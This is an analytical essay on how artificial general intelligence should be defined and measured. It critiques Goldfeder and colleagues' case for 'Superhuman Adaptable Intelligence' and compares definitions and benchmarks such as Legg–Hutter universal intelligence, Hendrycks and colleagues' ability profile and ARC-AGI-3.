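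Goldfeder and colleagues restate the no-free-lunch argument in terms of energy. A system with finite energy can use it to learn a few tasks or divide it among many. As the number of tasks approaches infinity, the energy available for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better on that set.

This argument is separate from the theorem, which doesn't involve energy. The argument assumes that the energy a system uses on one task doesn't help it with others. But a child who learns long multiplication once can then solve infinitely many multiplication problems. If multiplication counts as a single task, then the number of tasks and the share of energy each receives depend on how we divide up tasks.

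Suppose learning a task from scratch takes 1,001 units of energy, 1,000 of which go into background knowledge that all tasks use. A thousand separate specialists would need 1,001,000 units, while one system that learned all thousand tasks would need 2,000. If the tasks shared no knowledge, the generalist would save nothing. The energy argument against generalists is therefore strong for unrelated tasks and weak for related ones, and we have to look at the tasks to know whether they are related.

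The argument still works for infinitely many tasks if each needs some minimum amount of resources to itself, because no finite system could have learned them all. But a system could use resources on a task only once it came up, as SAI is supposed to do. An AGI defined by what it can learn could avoid the argument in the same way.

The system could also divide its energy unequally. If it gave half to the first task, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, every task would get some energy and the total would never exceed what the system has. The best-known formal definition of general intelligence uses similar weights.

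### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turn this into a formula. An agent takes actions, and its environment, which might be a maze or a game of chess, responds with observations and rewards. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is a weighted sum of its success in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate:

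Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 10-bit program would have a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.

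Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. In an intelligence test, the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to be 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for *k* = 5. Both answers are consistent with the first four numbers, and we choose 10 because its rule is simpler.

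They reply that the no-free-lunch theorem requires a uniform distribution over environments, and theirs isn't uniform. There are infinitely many environments, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite, whereas their weights add up to no more than 1. An agent can therefore score well without mastering everything, because failing in every environment above a certain complexity lowers its score very little.

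Specialists do badly on this measure. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, with a very simple learner that records which actions have paid off after which observations. The simple learner scores higher because it can exploit basic regularities almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter are less sure about people, but they think we might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms because much of the human brain deals with information from human senses, and LeCun would presumably agree.

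Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it contains *K*. The theoretical agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is uncomputable for the same reason. *K* is also somewhat arbitrary, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher, and Legg and Hutter say they know of no elegant solution.

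Some people reject the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does not accept Occam's razor as a justification for the definition. Wolpert says that Lattimore and Hutter, in similar work, assume short programs are more likely and then find that some algorithms do better under that assumption, which is consistent with his theorems. He is right that their work doesn't refute the theorems, but it does show that the theorems are no objection for someone who has good reason to expect simple patterns. The compression experiments provide some reason to expect them.

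Assuming only that simple problems are more likely doesn't help a learner much, though. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a learner can beat chance under this assumption, but they call their result "extremely weak." For search, Everitt and colleagues prove that no computable algorithm can use this assumption to do much better than trying points at random. A combination lock suggests why. "Closed for every number except 482,913" is a short description, but a thief who doesn't know the number can only keep guessing. Successful algorithms must rely on more specific facts, such as that nearby points tend to have similar values. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues' view that fast learning requires strong assumptions about the world, though one set of assumptions might work for a great many tasks.

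### The difficulty of planning

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue against generality without relying on averages. They say that much of what we mean by being able to do anything is planning, and that planning is intractable in the worst case. They cite Tom Bylander's 1994 analysis of STRIPS, a standard way of writing down planning problems. STRIPS describes a situation by a list of facts that are true or false, such as "the door is open," and an action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. Thirty facts allow about a billion situations (2^30), and each further fact doubles the number.

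Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists that reaches the goal is, in general, PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem. Every known method takes exponentially growing time on the hardest cases. The paper also cites 1998 work by Michael Littman and others, who found similar difficulty when actions have uncertain results.

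LeCun tells Manyika that the pioneers of AI learned this by experience. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve any problem by searching for an answer that passed a check. They had not realized that the search usually takes far too long. LeCun's example is the traveling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With only 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10^16 possible trips.

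But a worst-case result concerns the hardest examples of a problem, and the ones people need to solve may be much easier. In 2006 researchers found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. A near-optimal answer can also be good enough, such as a delivery route one percent longer than the shortest.

Worst-case difficulty also depends on the problem rather than on who is solving it. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 64 disks, this takes at least 2^64 − 1 moves, or about 585 billion years at one move per second, even for a player who has specialized in the puzzle for life.

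Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a specialist can restrict itself to environments where planning is easier. That is true, but a generalist that recognizes such an environment can use the same shortcut. They concede that planning is possible in practice, and claim only that there is no reason to expect breadth across arbitrary environments to require little computation. This claim is reasonable, but it does not show that broad competence is infeasible.

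### Best at everything or good at very much

The no-free-lunch theorem and the energy argument count against a system that is the *best* at everything, or even good at everything computable, but they set no limit on how many useful tasks one system can do well. Similarly, no clock is the most accurate at every moment of the day, because a stopped clock is more accurate than almost any working clock at the time it shows. A working clock that is a few seconds off all day is still more useful than a stopped one that is exactly right twice.

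The blog essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* makes a similar point in reply to the writer Kevin Kelly and to Erik Hoel. Kelly had argued in *Wired* that a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist, and Hoel had used the no-free-lunch principle to defend that view. The essay accepts that nobody can optimize everything at once, but finds no law that stops a broad system from far exceeding people at the tasks that matter. It adds that people's mental abilities are positively correlated, which would be unexpected if each came at the expense of the others.

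LeCun is right that no system can solve every problem, and Goldblum and colleagues have a version of the theorem that fits his words better than Wolpert's does. They prove that if a large dataset has random labels, almost certainly no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than chance on it. Almost all possible datasets are like this, so any system can learn only a tiny fraction of them. But this limit, like LeCun's count, applies to every machine.

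The neuroscientist Blake Richards, who shares LeCun's dislike of the term AGI, has argued the case more carefully. He accepts that the proof covers all possible tasks and that no such proof exists for the tasks people care about. He still expected separate systems for science, robotics and conversation, because the networks of 2022 transferred what they had learned to related tasks much better than to distant ones. His prediction depends on how much useful tasks have in common, so it could be wrong even though the theorem is correct.

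## Do existing definitions of AGI fail the paper's tests?

No theorem rules out a machine that is good at a very wide range of tasks, but people who want to build one still have to define it. Goldfeder and colleagues think nobody has defined it well enough to guide a whole field. They list seven definitions of AGI or of intelligence in a table and reject them all.

### Two axes and three tests

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system must already be able to *do* the tasks or only be able to *learn* them. The second is which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They considered a third axis for subjective experience but left it out because engineers have no test for it.

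The line between doing and learning is blurry, since learning is also something a system does. An examiner could teach a machine a newly invented card game, play against it, and score the result alongside arithmetic and translation. Two of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues treat as being about doing include tests of learning.

Under the paper's three tests, a goal must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. To be assessable, a goal needs a clear metric and should suggest what to work on next. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that definitions based on learning have an obvious metric, the speed of adaptation, while definitions based on what a system can do require an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

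### The seven verdicts

The definitions come from companies as well as researchers. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades systems by how many tasks they can do and how well. The definition about economically valuable work comes from OpenAI's charter, which also requires the systems to be "highly autonomous." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) quotes Hassabis's definition, about cognitive tasks, in an essay in *Science*. The other two are Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and a 2019 definition by François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning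 tests.

| Definition, in short | Credited to | Verdict | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility and proficiency | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general, and the target is too narrow |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Morris and colleagues | Not consistent | Covers only a subset of tasks |
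| Does pretty much any cognitive task humans can do | Hassabis | Not consistent | Centers on humans and seems to leave out physical tasks |
| Acquires skills efficiently over a scope of tasks | Chollet | Not consistent | Chollet calls human cognition general only in a limited sense |
| Does a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Morris and colleagues | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot supply so much direct performance |
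| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Legg and Hutter | Not feasible | Includes every computable environment |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Not assessable | The set of tasks to test would keep growing |

OpenAI's definition appears in two rows, with different verdicts. The verdicts are compatible, because the authors say that some definitions fail for several reasons and that each row gives only one. But crediting the definition to Morris and colleagues is a mistake. They quote it as OpenAI's, one of nine definitions they examine, and criticize it. They point out that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They also worry that nobody could measure the value a system creates until it was in use, and that legal or social obstacles might keep a capable system out of use.

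The other sentence that the table credits to them, in quotation marks, is a rough summary of their approach and does not appear in the sections where they define AGI.

### General as opposed to narrow

All four "not consistent" verdicts depend on reading "general" as nearly "universal." If Hassabis had called his system "human-level AI," a term LeCun himself uses, the inconsistency would disappear without any change to the system.

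Chollet's definition is the oddest one to fail, because Goldfeder and colleagues say that SAI is most similar to it. They differ from him in two ways. They refuse to call this kind of intelligence general, and they reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. The second difference is a real disagreement about method, but his definition fails in the table because of the first. He admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which they call a contradiction in terms. That seems no more contradictory than calling a road fairly straight. His definition also mentions "a scope of tasks," so anyone using it has to say which tasks they mean.

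The history of the term suggests that its inventors meant "not narrow." The Chinese technology site Huxiu tells the story in an article whose title asks why we still won't call GPT-6 AGI, 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). By about 2000, people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters. In 2001 a group of researchers who wanted to return to the field's original ambition were planning a book and could not agree on a title. They rejected "Real AI," and nobody liked "Synthetic Intelligence." Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence," because the book was about machines with general abilities. (The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but hardly anyone had noticed.)

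Engineers also use "general" for machines that can't do everything. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, compares language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was more flexible than its predecessors because it could follow programs with loops and conditions. It was extremely slow by today's standards and could never have finished many calculations, but people still call it general-purpose.

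The complaint that Hassabis leaves out physical tasks is stronger. Mitchell recalls that in 1965 Herbert Simon predicted machines that could do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky promising a machine within eight years that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Researchers then ran into Moravec's paradox and narrowed the definition of AGI to "cognitive" tasks. She thinks the word "most" in OpenAI's sentence similarly leaves out jobs that need physical intelligence. Someone who hears that AGI has arrived might reasonably expect it to do physical work too. Because the name can mislead, the restriction should be stated clearly, but it doesn't make the goal inconsistent.

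### Scoring a model against a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to an actual test of AGI than the others in the table. They start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing are below it, and many narrow abilities are below those. Hendrycks and colleagues choose ten broad abilities and give each 10 points, so a perfect score of 100 percent means AGI.

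They then divide the points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. Many of the sample questions would be easy for most adults. One asks whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, and another asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. They published scores for two OpenAI models:

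| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

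Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information, such as the plot of a film the user showed the model last weekend. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, which psychologists test by asking people to sort cards by an unstated rule and telling them only whether each choice was right or wrong.

These items are the closest to what Goldfeder and colleagues care about, and together they are worth 11 points out of 100, so a system could fail all of them and still score 89 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 percent and no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also say that their equal weights are only one reasonable choice. An advocate of SAI could object that the weights undervalue learning. This would be a better criticism than the table's, because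 it would apply whatever Hendrycks and colleagues called their goal.

The definition does well by another set of standards. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions to see which claims each would support, rates this definition's family highly for building on a century of test construction and for stating precisely whom it compares the machine with. Its main criticism is that the definition leaves unclear whether a system may wait for someone to prompt it.

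The scores are now out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5. Newer evidence suggests that abilities remain uneven, though the gaps are smaller. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts chosen because people find them simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently on closely related prompts. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four independent questions in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across all the models.

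### Feasibility and measurement

The paper should have judged Morris and colleagues' definition differently. They define five levels of performance. "Emerging" systems are equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent," "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. A system can reach any of these levels on a narrow task or on a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman but narrow. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" and considered "Competent AGI" the best match for many existing definitions of AGI.

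Competent AGI requires the skill of a median practitioner on *most* cognitive tasks. Finite resources don't seem to rule this out. A large city has finite resources, and its residents include people of at least median skill at nearly every cognitive task humans do. A machine with one specialist module per task would also meet the standard, and Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining specialists into larger systems. How much such a machine would cost is an open engineering question, and the paper offers no estimate.

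The table also wrongly describes Morris and colleagues as favoring direct performance over adaptation. They make the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality, because developers cannot prepare a system for every use in advance. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for SAI for nearly the same reason.

The paper could more fairly have criticized Morris and colleagues' definition as not assessable, because it leaves open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high, but probably not 100%, because individual people's abilities are also uneven. They propose no benchmark and say that any good one would have to keep adding new tasks. Showing that a system is not AGI at a given level would be easier, since a tester would only have to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot. Supporters of the term AGI are aware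 of this gap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on Morris and colleagues' levels, says that a lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress, and proposes a framework of cognitive abilities to provide that grounding.

The table's objection to Legg and Hutter's definition has a similar problem. The definition is a scale without a pass mark, so it sets no particular score that could be infeasible for a machine to reach. A scale can be useful even if no machine can reach every score on it. A stronger objection would have been that the scale is very hard to use, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge.

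The table lists the remaining definition, OpenAI's, as impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing. Economies do keep producing new jobs, but shops also keep selling new products, and statisticians still measure inflation by pricing a sample of goods that they update periodically. Testers could sample tasks from existing occupations in the same way, and Morris and colleagues, despite their criticism, count economic value as a potential yardstick. The test would be expensive, and people would argue about the sample. They would argue about the sample in an SAI test too, since researchers can measure how fast a system learns only on tasks that somebody has chosen.

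### How much the name matters

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing over a word. They answer that "semantics are extremely important" when defining a field's end goal. They warn that people who misunderstand generality may form a false idea of how to build the machine and may set too narrow a goal, such as imitating humans.

*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) had already made a similar case. It argues that talk of AGI was supposed to help researchers converge on shared goals but has instead mired the field in controversy. Researchers disagree about what AGI is, the risks, and the motives and scientific standing of people who make claims about it.

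One reply is that technical names need not be literally true. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut, and physicists kept the name after they learned to split atoms. General relativity is more general than special relativity, but it isn't a theory of everything. Psychologists have long had a technical meaning for "general intelligence." *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about the phrase mostly without referring to psychologists' work on it.

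This reply works for experts, who can look up the definition, but less well for investors and governments, most of whom will go by the everyday meaning of the word when companies announce the goal to them. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a misleading name can do harm in those announcements.

The paper's evidence that the name has narrowed researchers' goals is weaker. It cites definitions modeled on humans, but not any project that pursued the wrong goal because of the name. The definitions are also less narrow than the paper suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, which they treat as one of several milestones. They separately define superintelligence, AI that can do all of AI research without people, and AI that makes human labor obsolete. Morris and colleagues expect that superhuman systems might do things no person can, such as decoding thoughts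 from brain signals or communicating with animals. This is very close to the second half of the definition of SAI, which requires useful skills beyond human reach.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

The term AGI must have some meaning, since several people have said that AGI is here and their critics have disputed specific points.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that the key property of AGI, generality, "has already been achieved." Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but replied that a system must also perform well, and that a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong does not yet perform well enough.

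In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of the University of California San Diego, who argued that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They started from an informal definition much like Hassabis's, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, writing for the university, they considered three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the middle includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the top requires revolutionary discoveries. They held that the best models had met the lower two and that few humans meet the top one. Chen concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

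Someone who thinks that people are specialists could accept that sentence and conclude that neither has general intelligence. Chen and his co-authors don't argue against this view. They call it coherent but set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. (The philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes the passage in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.) Goldfeder and colleagues published a defense of much the same view later that month.

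The two papers also disagree about learning. Critics often object that children learn a concept from a few examples while language models need enormous amounts of data. The commentary's answer, as quoted by another reader, is that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well now, but most of us would expect the fast learner to pick up a new game sooner, and SAI measures that ability to learn. With the two axes, someone could accept the commentary's verdict on what models can do and still give them a low score for learning.

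Other readers criticized the argument itself. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, yet accuse critics who say AGI needs a body of bias toward humans. Tim Maudlin objected that an enormous table of stored answers could in principle handle any typed conversation without being intelligent. This counts against using behavior as proof of intelligence, though it might not matter to an employer who only wanted the work done. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, argues that the authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI."

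In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson reportedly said that AI had passed a common-sense version of AGI, and LeCun objected, citing robots and self-driving cars. Robots are a weak objection to definitions such as those of Hassabis and Hendrycks, which exclude physical skills. Driving is a stronger objection because turning a steering wheel takes little dexterity, and the difficulty is mostly in seeing, predicting and deciding, which are cognitive tasks.

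When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." Neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). 虎嗅网 reports that when a journalist asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement, he answered that AGI was now more of a spiritual concept connected with the company's mission. Used this way, the term has almost no meaning. OpenAI had already put less weight on it in the principles it published in April, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Musser's *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* observes that the meaning of AGI "has slipped" since the days when only technical papers used the term.

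The term AGI becomes useful again once somebody defines it. Huxiu (虎嗅网) compares four standards for GPT-6, which give conflicting results: economic value (OpenAI), learning efficiency (Chollet), a profile of cognitive abilities (DeepMind) and the acceleration of research (Anthropic). Even on a single measure, the result can depend heavily on the reliability required. GPT-6 could work on its own for about 12 hours if the required chance of success was 50 percent, but for only 70 minutes if it was 80 percent.

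The article takes the disagreement as proof that AGI has not arrived, arguing that a machine past the threshold would end it. This doesn't follow, because people with different thresholds in mind could still disagree however good the machine becomes. Chen and his co-authors would accept the sort of gaps any individual person has. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in all ten abilities, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the systems tested in 2025 failed that standard because their abilities were so uneven. The same model could easily be AGI by Chen's standard and fall well short of Hendrycks's.

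## What is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, and can it be measured?

Goldfeder and colleagues reject other definitions for being infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to test, so it is fair to hold their own to the same standard. They define SAI as intelligence that "is capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do," and that can also adapt to tasks outside the human domain "that have utility."

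### The definition, clause by clause

"Adapting" means that the system doesn't need to have the skill yet. An SAI that knew nothing about pianos would still qualify if it could learn to tune them better than people do. It could presumably lose that skill later while learning another, since Goldfeder and colleagues don't require it to master all human tasks at once. The definition also sets no deadline, so a system that took centuries to learn piano tuning would satisfy it, and learning time is left to the metric.

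"Exceed humans" could refer to the average adult, the average professional or the best person alive. Most adults can't tune a piano, so beating the average adult at it would be easy. The proposal seems to mean the best person, because it denies that even Carlsen is good at chess. Taken literally, exceeding humans is also impossible at a few tasks. For example, a careful person never loses at tic-tac-toe, so no machine can do better. Changing the wording to "match or exceed" would fix this second problem.

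The definition in the box covers "any task humans can do," but the abstract has "anything important that we can do," and the closing discussion also refers to important tasks. A system that could learn every profession but never beat people at balancing a spoon on the nose would meet only the abstract's definition. That definition seems more sensible, though someone has to decide what is important. Both versions include physical work, so an SAI would need a body, or at least the use of one.

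The paper does not define "utility." It uses the word to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks, mentions economic value and societal agreement as possible meanings, and leaves the choice to others because it is "largely orthogonal" to the argument. Yet the choice decides which systems qualify. Learning to predict which advertisements people will click has obvious economic value. Deciphering Linear A, the unread script of ancient Crete, has almost none, though many people would be glad to see it done.

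The definition also leaves unclear whether an SAI must be able to learn *all* useful tasks beyond human reach or only some. AlphaFold already meets this half of the definition if some are enough, but no machine ever will if all are required, because some useful tasks, such as predicting next week's lottery numbers, are impossible. The definition probably means all useful tasks that a machine could learn, but nobody has a list of those.

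### What "speed" leaves open

Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure SAI by how fast an agent acquires new skills. They also mention the range of tasks it can learn, its reliability and "realistic resource constraints," but give no formula for combining these with speed. Anyone running the test would first have to decide how to do that.

Learning speed can be measured in time or in amount of practice, and the choice can change which learner counts as faster. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, overtook the strongest chess program of its day after about four hours of training, during which it played many millions of games. A person who played eight games a day for fifty years would play about 146,000. AlphaZero therefore learned chess much faster than any human if we count hours, but much more slowly if we count games. The amount of practice matters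 more when practice is expensive or dangerous, as in surgery, and time matters more when a simulator can supply as much practice as the learner wants.

The tester must also decide how good the system has to become. Suppose system A learns to classify X-rays with 90 percent accuracy after 50 examples but never gets past 92 percent. System B needs 5,000 examples to reach 90 percent but keeps improving until it reaches 99 percent. Radiologists score 95 percent. A scores better on the metric because it learns a hundred times faster, but only B meets the definition on this task, because it exceeds humans.

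The obvious fix is to time how long each system takes to pass 95 percent. B then has a finite time, A never finishes, and the metric agrees with the definition. However, this makes human performance the threshold, and Goldfeder and colleagues object to anchoring benchmarks to human performance. They point out that systems can surpass people through self-play, evolutionary search or large-scale simulation without imitating them. That is true of training, but a tester still has to know how well people do before calling a system superhuman. For tasks beyond human reach, there is no human score, so the tester would need another standard, such as the accuracy at which a prediction becomes useful to a drug designer.

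The choice of tasks and the way the tester combines the results also matter. If one system learns cooking in 10 hours and law in 1,000, while another needs 100 hours for each, the second has a much lower average, 100 hours against 505. But a tester who counted how many tasks each system could learn in 50 hours would prefer the first.

Prior training is probably the hardest problem. A Spanish speaker will usually learn Portuguese faster than someone who speaks only English, without being any better at learning languages. The reason for the difference may not matter to an employer who needs a Portuguese speaker by summer, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know which of them learns better. In the extreme case, a system already knows the task and needs no time to learn it. Without some correction for what a system knew beforehand, developers could raise its score by training it in advance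 on everything a tester might ask, and speed of learning would become another measure of what a system can already do.

### Chollet's efficiency and Wang's adaptation

The definition closest to SAI comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks. His measure explicitly accounts for the system's priors (what it knows before it starts), its experience (the practice it gets) and the task's generalization difficulty (roughly how far the test situations differ from those it practiced on).

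In Chollet's formal version, a learning system works on a task by producing a "skill program." During training, the system responds to situations, gets feedback and keeps revising the program, which is then evaluated on new situations. For example, the learning system might be an algorithm that trains neural networks to play video games, and the skill program would be the finished network for one game. Chollet attributes intelligence to the algorithm and only skill to the network, however well it plays.

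*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes Chollet's measure as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed. If two programs reach the same standard at a new card game after 100 hands, a test of speed alone would score them equally. But if a programmer had given one of them a good strategy beforehand, the other would score higher on Chollet's measure. Chollet warns that with unlimited priors or unlimited practice, developers can reach any level of skill without building a system that copes well with novelty.

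Chollet's terms are easier to state than to measure. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker asks what kind of efficiency Chollet means. He bases his formal definitions on algorithmic information theory, the field that Kolmogorov complexity comes from, so their exact values can't be computed either. As a practical alternative, he designed tests whose tasks assume very little knowledge.

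He agrees with much of the SAI paper's first position. He notes that people are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. He concludes that human intellect is highly specialized and that it makes no sense to pursue general intelligence in an absolute sense. He still wants to measure machines against people, because researchers can, for now, assess intelligence only on the tasks that matter to people. He also allows that machines could learn more efficiently than people do, or across a broader range of tasks.

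Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, had been defining intelligence as adaptation for longer. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls it "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources." *A General Theory of Intelligence*, another of his papers, defines "insufficient" to mean that the system is finite, stays open to new information and has to work in real time. A system that already had all the knowledge and time it needed would not need to adapt.

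Wang judges adaptation by whether the system would reach its goal if the future were consistent with its past experience, not by whether it actually succeeds. By this standard, a commuter who leaves home in time for a train that has always been punctual has acted intelligently even if the train breaks down that morning. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests that success should count for somewhat more, partly because we judge animals and human experts by it. SAI gives success much more weight than that, since a system that adapted sensibly but still did worse than people would not qualify.

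SAI is a more ambitious goal than these definitions because it requires the learner to end up better than people and includes tasks that people cannot do. But it leaves out the terms that made Chollet's definition precise. The proposal does not specify whether to correct for prior knowledge, and its case for self-supervised learning suggests that no correction is wanted, because background knowledge is meant to make learning fast. That choice is defensible if the aim is to build useful machines, but it means SAI and Chollet's measure could rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

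A focus on adaptation does not automatically lead to specialized systems. In a 2006 paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, Wang complained that mainstream research dealt with problems in particular domains, and urged the field to build general-purpose systems that adapt.

### ARC-AGI-3

The closest thing to an SAI test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. In its earlier tests, the test-taker saw a few examples of colored grids changing according to a hidden rule and had to produce the next grid. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of small video games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

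The designers had to make all the decisions that Goldfeder and colleagues left open. Their unit is the action, meaning a key press or a click, and the required skill is finishing a level. The tasks are original games, and the designers keep 110 of them private so that developers can't train on them. The only prior knowledge the games rely on is ideas that psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early, such as that objects persist and can collide. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures.

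For each level, the score compares the player's actions with a human baseline and squares the ratio:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25 percent and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level counts five times as much as the first. The testers stop an AI once it has used five times as many actions as the median person, at which point it could earn at most 4 percent for the level.

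The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people to a game, and a successful attempt typically took about eight minutes. It kept only the games that at least two people had finished, which is why it can report that humans can solve 100 percent of them. Many of the others who tried those games failed. The baseline for each level comes from roughly the median performer among those who completed it. Because this excludes everyone who got stuck, the baseline is harder to match than an average over all participants.

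When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another. It used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels. The ARC Prize results page lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent in November. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent came from the foundation's standard set-up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard scores for three later models, which are also well below the highest ones listed for them:

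| Model | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
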